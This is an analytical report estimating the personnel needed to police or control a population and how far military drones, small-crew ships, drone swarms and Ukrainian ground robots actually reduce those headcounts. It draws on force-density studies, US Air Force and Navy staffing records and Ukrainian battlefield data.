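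Quinlivan calculated that policing a single city of a million people with a little over 10 troops per 1,000 residents could tie up about a quarter of the regular infantry battalions in the US Army of 1995, and that every infantry soldier would have served there within two years. He concluded that many countries were too big for outsiders to stabilise.

Local forces reduce the total needed because they live where they work and don't have to rotate. Kneece and colleagues assumed two foreign troops for every three local ones in their projections. Of the 200,000 troops, 80,000 would then be foreign, and with a third of the foreign force deployed at any time, the total falls from 600,000 to 360,000. A ruler holding his own country can do without most of this rotation, but he still needs some if he distrusts local recruits and brings in units from other regions.

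These headcounts already include the staffing factor, which is separate from rotation. As a rough estimate, dividing the 200,000 by five leaves at most 40,000 people at work at any moment, or 4 per 1,000 inhabitants, and fewer after subtracting the cooks and clerks.

### Presence or firepower

Force density counts everyone in the security force equally, whether they are a constable who knows every family in a village or a gunner in an artillery battery twenty kilometres away. This did little harm when planners only wanted to know how many people to send. It is a serious problem when estimating how many of those people machines could replace, because a drone that does the gunner's job may be useless for the constable's.

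Quinlivan's reasoning suggests that the ratio mostly measures presence, because a force must be near people to protect and control them and so has to grow with the population. The firepower needed to defeat a band of guerrillas depends more on the guerrillas than on the number of people in the country. The units that armies send support this reading. According to Quinlivan, all the peace operations of his time relied on infantry, with artillery, aviation and engineers in support. Artillery crews could stand in for infantry after suitable training, but they would then work on foot as infantry do. *Tailored Force Requirements for Counterinsurgency Strategies* likewise finds that strategies centred on the population need a higher density than those centred on the enemy, and attributes this to the labour of protecting and coercing people.

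Iraq is a rough test of whether better equipment reduces the number of people needed. At the height of the American reinforcement in summer 2007, US, allied and Iraqi forces numbered almost exactly 20 per 1,000 inhabitants, according to Kneece and colleagues. This was the same density as in Malaya in 1952, although the Americans had surveillance aircraft and guided weapons that the British had lacked. Iraq may have been the harder war, so the equipment may still have reduced the number needed, but the comparison makes it unlikely that half a century of improvement in weapons had cut it many times over.

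The campaigns in these studies all began before small, cheap drones became common, and people did nearly all the watching and guarding. Their force densities are therefore a suitable starting headcount. For a country under occupation or in revolt, McGrath's 4.1 police per 1,000 residents gives a rough idea of the police share, however machines change the fighting. In the country of ten million, that is 41,000 people.

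Malaya's police share was much larger. Even if machines had replaced all 40,000 regular soldiers there and had needed no operators or mechanics, the 71,100 police and special constables would have remained, which is almost 13 per 1,000 inhabitants.

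## Counting the people behind uncrewed aircraft and small-crew ships

In the forces counted so far, people did nearly all the work. To estimate how much machines reduce these headcounts, we must count everyone it takes to run a machine, including people who never go near it. The US armed forces have a long public record of trying to save staff with machines. The Air Force began flying large drones in great numbers in the 2000s, and the Navy started cutting its warship crews in 2001.

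A machine can reduce the number of people needed for each hour of flying or each ship at sea while the total number of people stays the same or rises, because its owner uses it more:

total people = units of output × people per unit of output

Work can also move to a distant base, a contractor or a repair yard, where the people who do it are not counted as crew. Checking a claimed saving in personnel therefore means comparing people per unit with total people and looking for work that has moved.

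### One drone over one place

The MQ-1 Predator and its larger successor, the MQ-9 Reaper, are armed surveillance drones that pilots fly by satellite link, often from another continent. *Rethinking the Role of Remotely Crewed Systems in the Future Force*, a 2021 brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), breaks down the staff of one combat line, which has four aircraft and 108 people. The mission control element, at a home base, has 49 people, and the launch and recovery element, at an airfield closer to the target, has 59.

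The control element includes ten pilots and ten sensor operators, who aim the cameras. The airfield has another three of each, because a signal takes more than half a second to travel to the aircraft and back by satellite, which is too slow for landing by hand. Keeping one drone in the air therefore takes 13 two-person crews. The line has two pilots on duty at any moment, one flying and one on standby at the airfield. Thirteen pilots for two posts is 6.5 per post, which is above a staffing factor of five but about the same as in many American prisons.

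Pilots and sensor operators are only 26 of the 108 people. More than half are maintainers, who have to work where the aircraft land. Niles reports in *Unmanned Aircraft Need Too Many People Says Air Force Commander* that Lieutenant General James Slife, while head of Air Force Special Operations Command, complained that an MQ-9 needs one ground crew for takeoffs and landings and another for a mobile air conditioner that cools its electronics. Taking the pilot out of the aircraft protects the pilot but leaves 59 people at a forward airfield that an enemy may be able to attack.

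Better software could remove only some of these people. CSIS recommends automatic takeoff and landing, which would remove the six aircrew at the airfield. The Army already uses it on its version of the MQ-1. Merging the jobs of pilot and sensor operator could save ten more people in the control element, leaving 92. Even a drone that needed no pilots or sensor operators would take 82 people, a reduction factor of only 1.3. Having one operator fly several of these drones could not exceed that factor unless each drone also needed fewer people for maintenance. Small, cheap drones like those used in Ukraine probably need much less maintenance per aircraft, so the limit applies only to large ones.

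### Why the Air Force counts nearly 200 people

The Air Force's own figures are higher. Creech Air Force Base's *Top 10 RPA myths busted* puts the staff of one round-the-clock patrol at nearly 200 (RPA stands for remotely piloted aircraft, the Air Force's term for large drones). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Apples and Oranges* gives about 170. The main difference from the CSIS figure is the analysts who watch the video and turn it into intelligence reports. The Guardian's *Staffing to operate a drone patrol of a single area* (2015) includes them in its breakdown:

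| Job | Launch and recovery | Mission control | Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots | 4 | 10 | |
| Sensor operators | 4 | 10 | |
| Mission coordinators | | 10 | |
| Maintenance | 55 | 8 | 14 |
| Video and signals analysts | | | 42 |
| Weapons and tactics | | | 16 |
| Leadership | | 16 | 23 |
| Total | 63 | 54 | 95 |

The whole patrol takes 212 people, or 117 without the 95 in the analysis column. The 117 is close to CSIS's 108, and adding the 95 analysis staff to that 108 gives 203, close to the Air Force's figure. Subtracting the 108 from the lower figure of 170 leaves only about 60 analysis staff, so the lower figure is probably based on a smaller analysis team.

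The Global Hawk, a high-flying surveillance drone that collects far more imagery, takes about 260 people per patrol, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. About 160 of them are imagery analysts, which leaves about 100 for everything else, almost the same as for the smaller drones. The counts therefore differ mostly because some drones give analysts more material to examine.

CSIS leaves out the analysts because a crewed aircraft with the same cameras would need just as many. That makes sense when comparing crewed with uncrewed aircraft, but an estimate of how many people it takes to watch a population has to include them, because people or software must examine the footage.

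At 200 people per patrol, each hour the drone spends over its target takes about 40 hours of paid work, if everyone works the same 1,750 hours a year as the Army's civilian guards. The same 200 people could fill 40 permanent guard posts. Air Force Reserve Command says the work draws on more than 30 Air Force career fields, including weather forecasting, so it is hard for these people to do one another's jobs. A patrol may therefore depend on several small groups of specialists.

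### More hours in the air, but no fewer people

CSIS found that the average MQ-9 drone flew almost 1,500 hours in its busiest year and the average MQ-1 drone more than 1,300, while most crewed surveillance aircraft flew between 400 and 800. The number of people attached to a drone depends little on how much it flies, so the drones' personnel cost per flying hour was considerably lower than that of the crewed aircraft.

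Yet the total number of people did not fall. In 2017 the two types of drone together flew 385,000 hours, roughly six times as many as all the Air Force's crewed surveillance aircraft. These flights mostly met demand that crewed aircraft had never been able to satisfy, so the Air Force added the drone units to its existing ones. For example, the crewed U-2 spy plane, which does much the same job as the Global Hawk, flew a steady 16,000 to 17,000 hours a year from 2010 to 2017, even as the Global Hawk's yearly hours passed 32,000.

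The number of patrols rose quickly. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported an early count of 37 and a goal of 50 by 2011. The Air Force later reached 65, then got permission to drop to 60 because its crews were overworked. At the same time, the magazine reported, the Pentagon planned to raise the total to 90 by giving more patrols to the Army, special operations forces and contractors. At 170 people each, 37 patrols take about 6,300 people and 65 take about 11,000. To fly 65 patrols with the original 6,300, the Air Force would have had to cut each patrol to 97 people. Instead it ran short of staff, and in September 2019, 20 percent of its drone pilot posts and 28 percent of its sensor operator posts were vacant.

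General Atomics, which makes the Predator and the Reaper, helped pay for the CSIS brief. The finding that drones had not reduced total staff is somewhat more credible because it goes against the company's interests. The explanation that commanders' demand was responsible, and the advice to use remotely crewed machines more widely, suit the company better. CSIS's comparison of staff per aircraft may also undercount staff, because it relies on official figures that leave out civilians and contractors.

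Rising demand is good evidence of what governments tend to do with more efficient machines, but weaker evidence of the smallest possible staff, because commanders chose to ask for more flights. A ruler who mainly wanted to depend on fewer people could refuse the extra flights and employ fewer staff. Even so, each patrol by these large drones would still need between 100 and 200 people.

### Cutting crews on cruisers and destroyers

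The Navy experimented with smaller crews on ordinary warships. Crews on cruisers and destroyers shrank by about 16 percent between 2001 and 2009, according to *Military Readiness* (2010), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The Navy also lowered its calculation of how many enlisted sailors these ships needed by even more, about 20 percent.

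Part of this reduction came from changing the assumptions. The Navy raised the standard working week in its staffing model from 67 hours to 70, which cuts the calculated crew by about 4 percent without moving any work to machines. It also measured only the work done at sea, assuming without testing that crews had less to do in port. Sailors told GAO that their work in port was growing, and stricter rules for guarding docked ships were adding to it. The Navy had also cut back the shore workshops that helped crews with repairs.

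In 2010 the Navy concluded that the smaller crews had harmed its ships' readiness and began adding sailors again. GAO's *Navy Force Structure* (2017) found that personnel costs had fallen for most types of ship but that higher maintenance costs had offset the savings. Repair backlogs had also grown. Navy officials blamed the smaller crews, longer deployments and other factors, and GAO did not separate their effects. Maintenance costs kept rising for most types of ship after the Navy partly restored the crews, so the smaller crews were probably not the only cause.

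The Navy later remeasured the work, including work in port. It then raised the required crew of its main class of destroyers by 32 people, or about 10 percent, and that of a class of amphibious transport ships by 23, or about 6 percent, according to GAO. Much of the earlier reductions in crew size had evidently come from not counting some of the work.

### The Littoral Combat Ship

The Littoral Combat Ship, a small, fast warship for coastal waters, was a bolder attempt. The Navy planned a core crew of 40, plus 15 to 20 sailors for whatever mission equipment the ship carried, compared with about 170 people on a frigate and about 250 on a destroyer. GAO's *Littoral Combat Ship* (2014) describes a plan in which the crew would mostly operate the ship, people on shore would do its paperwork, and contractors would fly in to maintain it. Three crews would take turns on two ships.

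The Navy tested the plan on USS Freedom during a ten-month deployment to Singapore in 2013. It had already added ten sailors to the core crew because it feared that 40 would be too few, and it soon made the increase permanent. Even so, the sailors averaged about six hours of sleep a day, compared with a Navy standard of eight. They relied on the mission crew to stand watch and repair engines. At least two contractors were on board at all times, and engineering sailors told GAO that the ship would not have got under way without them.

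GAO estimated that each ship's yearly cost, including its purchase, was approaching or might exceed that of frigates and other ships with larger crews. The Pentagon objected that cost data for different types of ship were not comparable, and GAO accepted that its estimates were uncertain.

Contractors did about 95 percent of the maintenance on one of the two versions of the Littoral Combat Ship in 2020, according to Navy Times (2023). By late 2023, Navy maintenance teams from shore had taken over more than 60 percent of that work. On the other version, the Freedom variant, the Navy had increased the crew from about 40 to more than 90, and the crew did 75 percent of the maintenance. In 2024 the Navy said it was moving to one larger crew per ship, big enough to do the maintenance itself, according to updates to GAO's *Littoral Combat Ship* (2022).

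The number of sailors on board is a poor guide to how many people the small crew saved. The U.S. Navy had replaced the three crews for every two ships with two crews for each ship. Two core crews of 40 to 50 make 80 to 100 people per ship, roughly the same as one crew of just over 90. Switching from two small crews to one larger crew therefore about doubled the number of people on board but may hardly have changed the number of sailors on the payroll, not counting the mission crews and everyone on shore.

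The ship's other problems make it an imperfect test of small crews. The Navy had already retired seven of the 35 ships when it commissioned the last one in May 2026, according to Lendon's *The last ‘little crappy ship’*. The ships had suffered repeated mechanical failures, and critics considered them poorly defended against missiles and drones. Better machinery would have made a small crew more workable. But the Navy more than doubled the crew on ships it had decided to keep, which suggests it no longer thought the original number was enough.

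### Navy crews in 2026

The Navy is now trying to put more people on its ships. On average, its surface ships were 8 percent short of their required enlisted crew in October 2016 and 15 percent short in September 2020, according to GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2021). In a 2020 survey, two thirds of officers reported sleeping five hours or less a day on their latest deployment. By late 2023, the Navy's carriers, surface ships and attack submarines lacked nearly 14,000 enlisted sailors, Navy Times reported. Nearly two thirds of the ships' second-in-command officers said the shortage made repairs at sea moderately to extremely difficult.

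In May 2026, Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the Navy, told the Senate in *On the Posture of the United States Navy* (Caudle, 2026) that the Navy had 4,634 more sailors at sea and had filled 88.2 percent of its posts there. He also said it was setting up shore repair units in Norfolk and San Diego, because years of consolidation had left sailors with too few chances to learn repair work. The Navy is thus trying to restore the crews and shore support that it cut in the 2000s. A fill rate counts sailors regardless of their skills, and even the Navy's separate measure of skills counts some junior sailors as filling senior posts, according to gCaptain.

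A shortage of mariners ashore to relieve those at sea can stop ships from sailing. According to Caudle, the Navy's supply fleet had 4,868 posts at sea for civilian mariners and employed 6,146 of them, but it needed 8,805, or 1.8 per post, to cover absences. It had laid up 15 ships to free mariners for the others.

Most people in the Navy are not part of a ship's crew either. The Navy needs about 84,000 sailors to operate its ships and submarines, but has more than 334,000 people on active duty, according to American Homefront Project (2024). Many of the others do work unrelated to keeping ships running, so they can't all be counted as support for the crews. But removing all the crews would cut the active-duty Navy by only about a quarter, even if uncrewed ships needed no extra people ashore.

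### Uncrewed ships and drones that fly with fighters

Uncrewed ships are too new for anyone to know how many people they will need over years of service. CSIS reports a plan from around 2020 for 140 to 240 uncrewed or optionally crewed vessels over 30 years, and Caudle describes a future fleet that mixes crewed and uncrewed ships. But in July 2025 the Navy was still asking industry for comments on one of its main designs, the Modular Attack Surface Craft, according to NAVSEA, the Navy's shipbuilding and repair command.

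An uncrewed ship has nobody on board to make repairs, so it must be reliable enough to go without them, or people in port must do the work. If the first staffing figures for uncrewed ships cover only the remote operators, they will repeat the mistake of counting the Littoral Combat Ship's 40 sailors and leaving out its contractors.

The Air Force expects a much larger reduction in staff from its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, partly autonomous drones that will fly alongside fighters. In May 2025 it announced a unit in California to keep them ready for combat. A spokesperson said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New CCA Unit at Beale Won’t Be ‘Schoolhouse’ to Teach Pilots* that the unit would need "an order of magnitude" fewer people than a traditional fighter or drone unit. This was a plan for aircraft that had not yet flown and that the Air Force expected to have available between about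 2028 and 2030.

The saving would come partly from simpler maintenance, but mostly from flying the aircraft less. Because the drones have no pilots who need regular practice, the unit will keep them ready but rarely fly them, according to Air Force Reserve Command. If a unit has a tenth of the people and its aircraft fly a tenth of the hours, the number of people per flying hour is the same. That may suit an air force preparing for a war that might never come. A security force that has to watch a city every day would save much less, because its drones would be in the air all the time.

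## Working out how many machines one person can run

Small battlefield drones are far simpler than a Reaper, but even the smallest can each need up to six people to control and maintain them unless they follow a pre-programmed path, according to The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*. Armies and drone makers hope to reverse this ratio by having one person control many drones. How many machines one person can run depends mainly on how much attention each machine needs. The saving in total staff also depends on how many people the drones need for other work, such as maintenance.

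### A formula for machines per operator

Robotics researchers call the number of machines one person can run effectively *fan-out*. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derived it in 2003 from how long a robot can work alone and how much effort it then takes to instruct it. In its usual form the formula is:

machines per operator = (time a machine can be left alone ÷ attention it then needs) + 1

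A machine's time alone ends when its performance drops below an acceptable level, for example because it has stopped at an obstacle. Suppose a machine can work alone for ten minutes and then needs two minutes of attention. During those ten minutes the operator can attend to five other machines, so one person can run six. If each machine needs five minutes of attention, the operator can attend to only two others, and the total falls to three. A machine that someone has to steer constantly has no time alone, so the formula gives one machine per operator.

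A high result doesn't always mean more work gets done. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down lengthens the time before it needs help, but also delays its arrival. Extra robots are also useless if there are only two targets to find or the robots get in each other's way.

The formula counts only operators on duty, so with a staffing factor of five, running six machines day and night takes five people.

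### Why the real number is lower

An operator with six such machines would have no spare time, because six two-minute visits fill the twelve-minute cycle. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which operators did much worse once they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. Seventy percent of twelve minutes is 8.4 minutes, which is enough for four machines.

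Machines also don't ask for help at evenly spaced moments. When two need attention at once, one has to wait, because people can solve only one complex problem at a time. In a simple queueing model where the ten and two minutes are only averages and the actual times vary at random, each of the six machines would wait almost three minutes for its turn. Cummings and Mitchell add such waits to the formula:

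machines per operator = time alone ÷ (attention + waiting) + 1

Three minutes of waiting plus two of attention have the same effect as five minutes of attention, so the result is again three machines. With only three, the queue would be shorter, so the practical limit in this example is between three and six.

A machine also waits when its operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell tested this with twelve people, most of them officers or officer cadets, who each supervised four simulated drones on a bombing mission. The drones flew their routes automatically, while the operators handled changes of plan and, in most versions, armed and fired the weapons. Unnoticed problems caused 63 percent of the waiting when there were few changes of plan and 72 percent when there were many, much more than queues did.

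Including all the waiting reduced the predicted number of drones per operator by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the software. The reduction was smallest with the most automated version, which armed and fired by itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Operators coped worst with a version that recommended changes to the schedule, because they concentrated on perfecting the schedule and lost track of the drones. The percentages are rough because only three people used each version. Reductions of this size would bring the six machines in the example down to between two and four.

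The number of robots one person can run also depends on how much that person trusts them. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes how long a robot can work alone from how long its operator believes it can. In the study, the two most common formulas both overestimated how many robots people managed, and Perkins and colleagues argue that the error grows as the gap between the two times widens. If an operator distrusts a machine that can work alone for ten minutes and checks it every four, and each check takes two minutes, the formula gives three machines instead of six. An operator who trusts a machine too much leaves it stuck.

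Some findings are more favourable to automation. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* reports that, in its analysis, the largest manageable team was always at least as big as the usual formula predicts. It also reports that a simulated team surveyed an area much faster when a good rule, rather than first come, first served, determined which robot got help next. Software could set this order for the operator. But these results come from mathematics and simulation, and human operators miss things.

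### Giving one order to many machines

Tests with far larger groups seem to contradict all this. DroneDJ's *New Raytheon tech lets a single operator control 130 drones* (2022) describes a test by the defence company Raytheon in which one person ran 130 machines. Software divided up the work. The operator assigned missions to the group and looked at what it had found, but gave no direct orders to individual drones, according to Popular Science's *An inside look at how one person can control a swarm*.

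*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) explains that giving one command to many robots divides the time spent on the command among them. If two minutes of attention serve ten drones at once, each drone takes only twelve seconds, and the formula gives 51 drones per operator instead of six. This may be why a 2007 forecast proved too low. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a 2026 commentary from a British defence think tank, says the 2007 study put the limit at five vehicles even with perfect autonomy, and that one person can now control 100 drones.

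The limit therefore depends heavily on the task. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that in one simulated search, where people set goals for individual robots, adding robots beyond about eight brought diminishing returns. Its own experiments found some tasks with no such plateau. A shared order works as long as the machines can pursue the same goal without individual help. If ten of the 51 drones each find something at the same time, and the operator must examine each find for two minutes, the last drone waits 18 minutes. This will rarely happen when drones map a field, but it might happen constantly when they look for suspects in a crowd.

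### What Ukrainian units have used

Ukraine is the best place outside a laboratory to look for one person controlling many machines, because its army is short of people and uses enormous numbers of drones. In the strict sense, a *drone swarm* is a group of drones that share information and divide a task among themselves with little human control. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) points out that a hundred drones launched together on fixed routes are only a large salvo.

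The best-documented system comes from the Ukrainian-American company Swarmer. In a typical attack, an operator gives the drones a target zone and permission to attack. One drone searches for a Russian position and maps a route to it. Two others carry small bombs, and the software determines which one drops them and when. To Vima's *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield*, a reprint of a 2025 Wall Street Journal report, quotes a Ukrainian officer who said his unit had used the system more than a hundred times, usually with three drones, and that other units had used up to eight drones. Swarmer said it had tested the system with 25.

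It is harder to establish how often the swarms have been used in combat. In Defense One's *This Ukrainian startup has re-invented drone swarming* (2025), the company's founder claimed more than 70,000 operations, though that total may well include flights in which the drones didn't act as a group. Alex Fink, the company's American chief executive, argues in *NATO Drones* (Fink and Westlake, 2026) that Ukraine already uses swarm systems and that NATO should follow quickly. Fink's company would profit if NATO took this advice, so the officer's account of three drones, and sometimes eight, is better evidence.

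Three other systems have appeared more recently:

- Pasika, from the Lviv company Sine Engineering, lets attack drones fly to an area by themselves and circle there until the operator assigns them targets. A National Guard drone operator told The Straits Times that it had helped stop massed Russian assaults that might have been too fast for individual drones.
- Lasar's Group, a National Guard unit that flies heavy bomber drones, has put five bombers under one pilot to save manpower, as Mukhina (2026), in *One pilot, five bombers*, reported in August.
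- The defence ministry's multi-drone control carries cargo. The drones take off one after another and fly to a chosen point without satellite navigation, and the operator takes manual control only in the final minutes, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026), published in November.

The formula fits the cargo system well. Suppose a flight takes 20 minutes and the operator steers for the last four. The drone flies alone for the first 16 minutes, so one person can manage five drones if they arrive at least four minutes apart. Staggering the takeoffs helps space out the arrivals. If all five arrived together, the last would have to wait in the air for 16 minutes, and its battery might not last that long.

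The ministry reports that one of the first battalions to use the system doubled its deliveries within a month, but does not say how many people or drones were involved. If the same people made twice as many deliveries, the reduction factor per delivery would be two. But the battalion may have added crews, as the US Air Force did.

Units are sometimes short of drones rather than pilots. Most of Lasar's Group's crews were idle for part of 2025 because the state had not bought enough drones, according to *If not for US paying for 2,000 drones, we would have halted*. Putting five bombers under one pilot would have done little to help such a unit.

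### Doubts within the industry

Some of the strongest doubts about swarms come from people who build these machines. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who heads the Ukrainian drone software company The Fourth Law, calls swarms "totally overhyped" in The Standard's *Sci-fi or battlefield reality?*, an AFP report from 2026. He says they appeal to people because they make a good science fiction story, and he considers coordination between drones a small part of autonomy, which also covers navigation, choosing targets and carrying out an attack. Azhnyuk has a commercial interest in this view because he sells a rival approach. He isn't sceptical of automation itself, since his company is working towards full autonomy for vast numbers of drones. But his priorities fit the formula, because better navigation lengthens the time a drone can be left alone, whether or not it communicates with other drones.

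Ukrainian officials are cautious too. The head of the defence ministry's AI centre told AFP that swarms were still being tested, and the army's deputy commander-in-chief said existing projects were growing but not large-scale. RUSI also finds that nobody has used swarms on a meaningful scale in Ukraine, and prefers the term "single operator, multi-platform" for current systems. These judgements are compatible with hundreds of missions by groups of three, because a few units can use a system regularly while most of the army does not.

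Communications are one reason the groups remain small. The officer said Swarmer's drones at one stage exchanged so much information that they overloaded their network. Some Ukrainian analysts cited by The Straits Times in March 2026 expected mature swarms of tens of drones to take another two or three years, mainly because networks for larger groups are hard to build. The software also makes each drone more expensive, which matters because drones are destroyed so quickly in this war.

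People also need time to decide on targets. Fink told AFP that Swarmer does not trust its technology to decide what is a valid target and wants humans to keep making that decision. If an army lets software choose the targets, an operator can run more drones, but nobody is then left to refuse a particular attack.

### What happens to the rest of the team

Suppose three small drones each have a team of six, the upper end of the range. That makes 18 people, three of them operators. If one operator flies all three drones and the other 15 people stay, the total falls to 16. Cutting the number of operators by two thirds reduces the total by only 11 percent.

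Giving one pilot more drones barely reduces the number of people needed per drone. With one pilot flying all of them, 25 drones would take 126 people instead of 150, a fall of 16 percent. Even if one pilot could fly an unlimited number, each drone would still need its other five people, so the reduction factor could never exceed 6 ÷ 5 = 1.2.

Swarmer's own figures are better than this. The officer and the company's founder both say that a mission with three drones takes three people (a planner, an operator and a navigator) instead of nine. That is a threefold reduction, but it seems to cover only the people who plan and fly the mission. If those nine are among the 18, another nine people still prepare, arm and repair the drones, and the total falls from 18 to 12.

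| Arrangement for three drones | Planning and flying | Other work | Total | Reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate teams | 9 | 9 | 18 | 1 |
| One shared operator, nobody else shared | 7 | 9 | 16 | 1.1 |
| One shared planner, operator and navigator | 3 | 9 | 12 | 1.5 |
| The whole team of six shared | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

An older American test had the same limitation. One pilot flew four Predators at once, attacking with one while the other three circled, but each aircraft kept its own sensor operator, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Strike Predators Now Fly in Fours*. Sharing the pilot reduced the total crew from eight people to five. In Ukraine, RUSI notes, each drone operator relies on drivers and on specialists in communications, bomb assembly, electronic warfare and engineering.

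To reach the last row of the table, the people on the ground would have to serve several drones too. Automatic take-off and landing would help, but The Fourth Law still lists both among its next challenges. According to RUSI, the United States has launched 20 drones from one ground robot in a demonstration. This method could reduce the number of people needed at the launch site, but unless machines also load the drones beforehand, much of the work only moves to a depot.

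Repair is easier to avoid in war than in policing. An attack drone that destroys itself never needs repair, though a factory has to build its replacement. A drone that patrols a city comes back every day with worn parts and an empty battery. People would have less of this work only if the drones broke down less often or machines swapped the batteries and replaced the parts.

The formula for operators also works for ground crews, with flying time counted as the time a drone can be left alone and ground work as the time it needs attention. If a drone flies for 30 minutes and then needs ten minutes of work, one crew can keep four drones going. If better batteries or fuel cells tripled the flying time, the same crew could look after ten. Longer flying time would not reduce the work for one-way attack drones, since each attack uses up a drone that somebody has to prepare.

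## Measuring what drones and robots have replaced in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the largest test so far of machines doing soldiers' work. Besides aerial drones, Ukraine now sends ground robots to the front every day. To estimate from the war how many people machines can replace, we need to know which tasks machines have taken over, whether the armies now need fewer people, and whether lines with very few soldiers have held.

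Most of the evidence comes from the Ukrainian government or from units that are proud of their robots, and even official counts can disagree. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, reports that the General Staff's tally since 2022 was only 3,213 on 23 November, which is lower than the figure claimed for 2026 alone. Either one of the counts is wrong or they cover different things.

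### The last miles of the supply line

Trucks bring ammunition, food and batteries to distribution points in the rear. From there, pickups carry the loads forward, then motorcycles or all-terrain vehicles, and finally soldiers on their backs (Bidochko, *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*, 2026). Drones now attack the last stretch so constantly that ordinary vehicles can hardly use it, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). Ground robots have taken over more of the transport on this stretch than on the earlier ones.

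The defence ministry counts the supply and evacuation missions that units complete with ground robots and record in DELTA, the army's battlefield-tracking software. Слово и дело's *ВСУ впервые провели более 30 тысяч миссий с помощью НРК* (2026) gives the figures for the first ten months of 2026:

| Month | Missions |
|---|---|
| January | 7,511 |
| February | 7,960 |
| March | 9,072 |
| April | 11,028 |
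| May | 14,059 |
| June | 16,663 |
| July | 19,935 |
| August | 25,136 |
| September | 28,491 |
| October | 31,398 |

The ministry first published the August figure as 25,143, according to Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine’s ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (2026), so it has evidently made small corrections since. In October, robots completed a mission every 85 seconds on average. A year earlier, the monthly total was below 3,000, according to KATC (2026), an American television station.

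At least until May, the growth in missions came from more units using robots. The number of units using them rose from 117 in January to 230 in May, according to InternetUA's *50 тисяч місій за пів року* (2026). That works out at about 64 missions per unit in January and 61 in May.

Robots handle up to 90 percent of deliveries in one drone regiment, according to Bidochko. Kirichenko's *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026* cites a BBC report of the same share for front-line positions around the city of Pokrovsk. The 3rd Assault Brigade, which has a battalion of ground robots, says that about 95 percent of robot tasks are supply or evacuation and only 2 percent are combat. Khartiia, another unit known for its robots, describes a similar pattern.

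The brigade also reports that its robots moved 300 tonnes a month by early 2026, ten times as much as a year earlier. This is hard to reconcile with Interfax-Ukraine's *Syrsky* (2025), in which the commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, says all ground robots delivered nearly 300 tonnes in October 2025. One brigade would have moved about as much in January as the whole army did three months earlier. This isn't impossible, since robot use was growing fast, but the two figures may not measure the same thing.

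Evacuation is even harder to measure. The 3rd Assault Brigade says that robots now carry out all its evacuations of dead and wounded soldiers from the battlefield. But UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026) reports that robots do no more than 0.3 percent of all medical evacuations, a total that may include ambulance journeys far behind the front. The article also mistakes the ministry's national mission totals for those of the National Guard alone, so its figure deserves little weight.

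Robot rescues can be slow, and some use up several robots. In March 2026 a robot took 12 hours to fetch a casualty from about 12 kilometres away, and survived a drone strike on the way. In another case, a soldier was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. The Russians destroyed six robots sent to fetch him, and the seventh brought him back. Bidochko considers the loss of the six robots justified, because the alternative was to send rescue teams repeatedly through the same ground.

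### Why missions are not soldiers saved

According to *‘Robots don’t bleed’*, a CNN report by Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko, President Volodymyr Zelensky described 22,000 missions by drones and robots as 22,000 occasions on which lives were saved. That would be true only if every mission would otherwise have killed somebody. If one mission in a hundred would have killed or badly wounded a soldier (an invented figure), the roughly 31,000 missions in October spared about 310 people. This is still a large benefit, and it reduces the number of replacements the army must recruit.

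The labour saved depends on what each robot replaced. Fewer than 3,000 missions delivered nearly 300 tonnes in October 2025, which suggests an average load of a little over 100 kilograms, although robots can carry 200 to 300. Suppose that one operator spends three hours on a mission with a load of 100 kilograms:

- If the robot replaces four soldiers who each carry 25 kilograms on an eight-hour walk, 32 hours of work fall to three. The reduction factor is about ten.
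- If ten such missions replace one pickup that two people drove for two hours with a tonne of supplies, four hours of work rise to 30. Nobody is in danger on the road any more, but the job takes over seven times as much labour.
- If nobody would have dared to make the trip, the robot saves no labour at all, however useful the delivery is.

Even if every mission in October had replaced four soldiers on foot, the robots would have saved about a million hours, which is the labour of about 2,700 soldiers working twelve hours every day that month. About 250 soldiers would still have been needed as operators, and others as mechanics. УНІАН's *Цього року з фронту можна прибрати до 30% піхоти завдяки роботам* mentions that Ukraine's roughly 20,000 foreign volunteers are about 2 percent of its Defence Forces, which implies a total of about a million people. On these generous assumptions, the busiest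 month so far for ground robots saved the labour of about a quarter of one percent of the force.

Units also have a reason to record as many missions as they can, because each successful mission earns them points to spend on more equipment. Checks in DELTA may prevent units from inventing missions, but a unit could still split one load between two robots or start recording trips it used to leave out. The count also excludes trips on which the robot never arrived, because units log only successful missions.

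Better autonomy would reduce the operators' share of the work. In November 2026 a National Guard regiment said that one of its robots had driven nearly 20 kilometres without help from its operator, according to UA.News. Soldiers first had to build a three-dimensional model of the route with a laser sensor. Operators can then leave the robot alone for longer, but the preparation is worthwhile mainly on routes that robots use often.

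### One armed robot and a few prisoners

Combat is a small part of what ground robots do, but it is the part most relevant to replacing guards and police. In the best-known case, the Third Army Corps, which includes the 3rd Assault Brigade, said in late 2025 that one robot armed with a machine gun had held a front-line position for 45 days, with maintenance and reloading every 48 hours. Kirichenko attributes the claim to Ukrainian officials, and Kottasová and colleagues attribute it to the corps. Neither report cites an independent witness.

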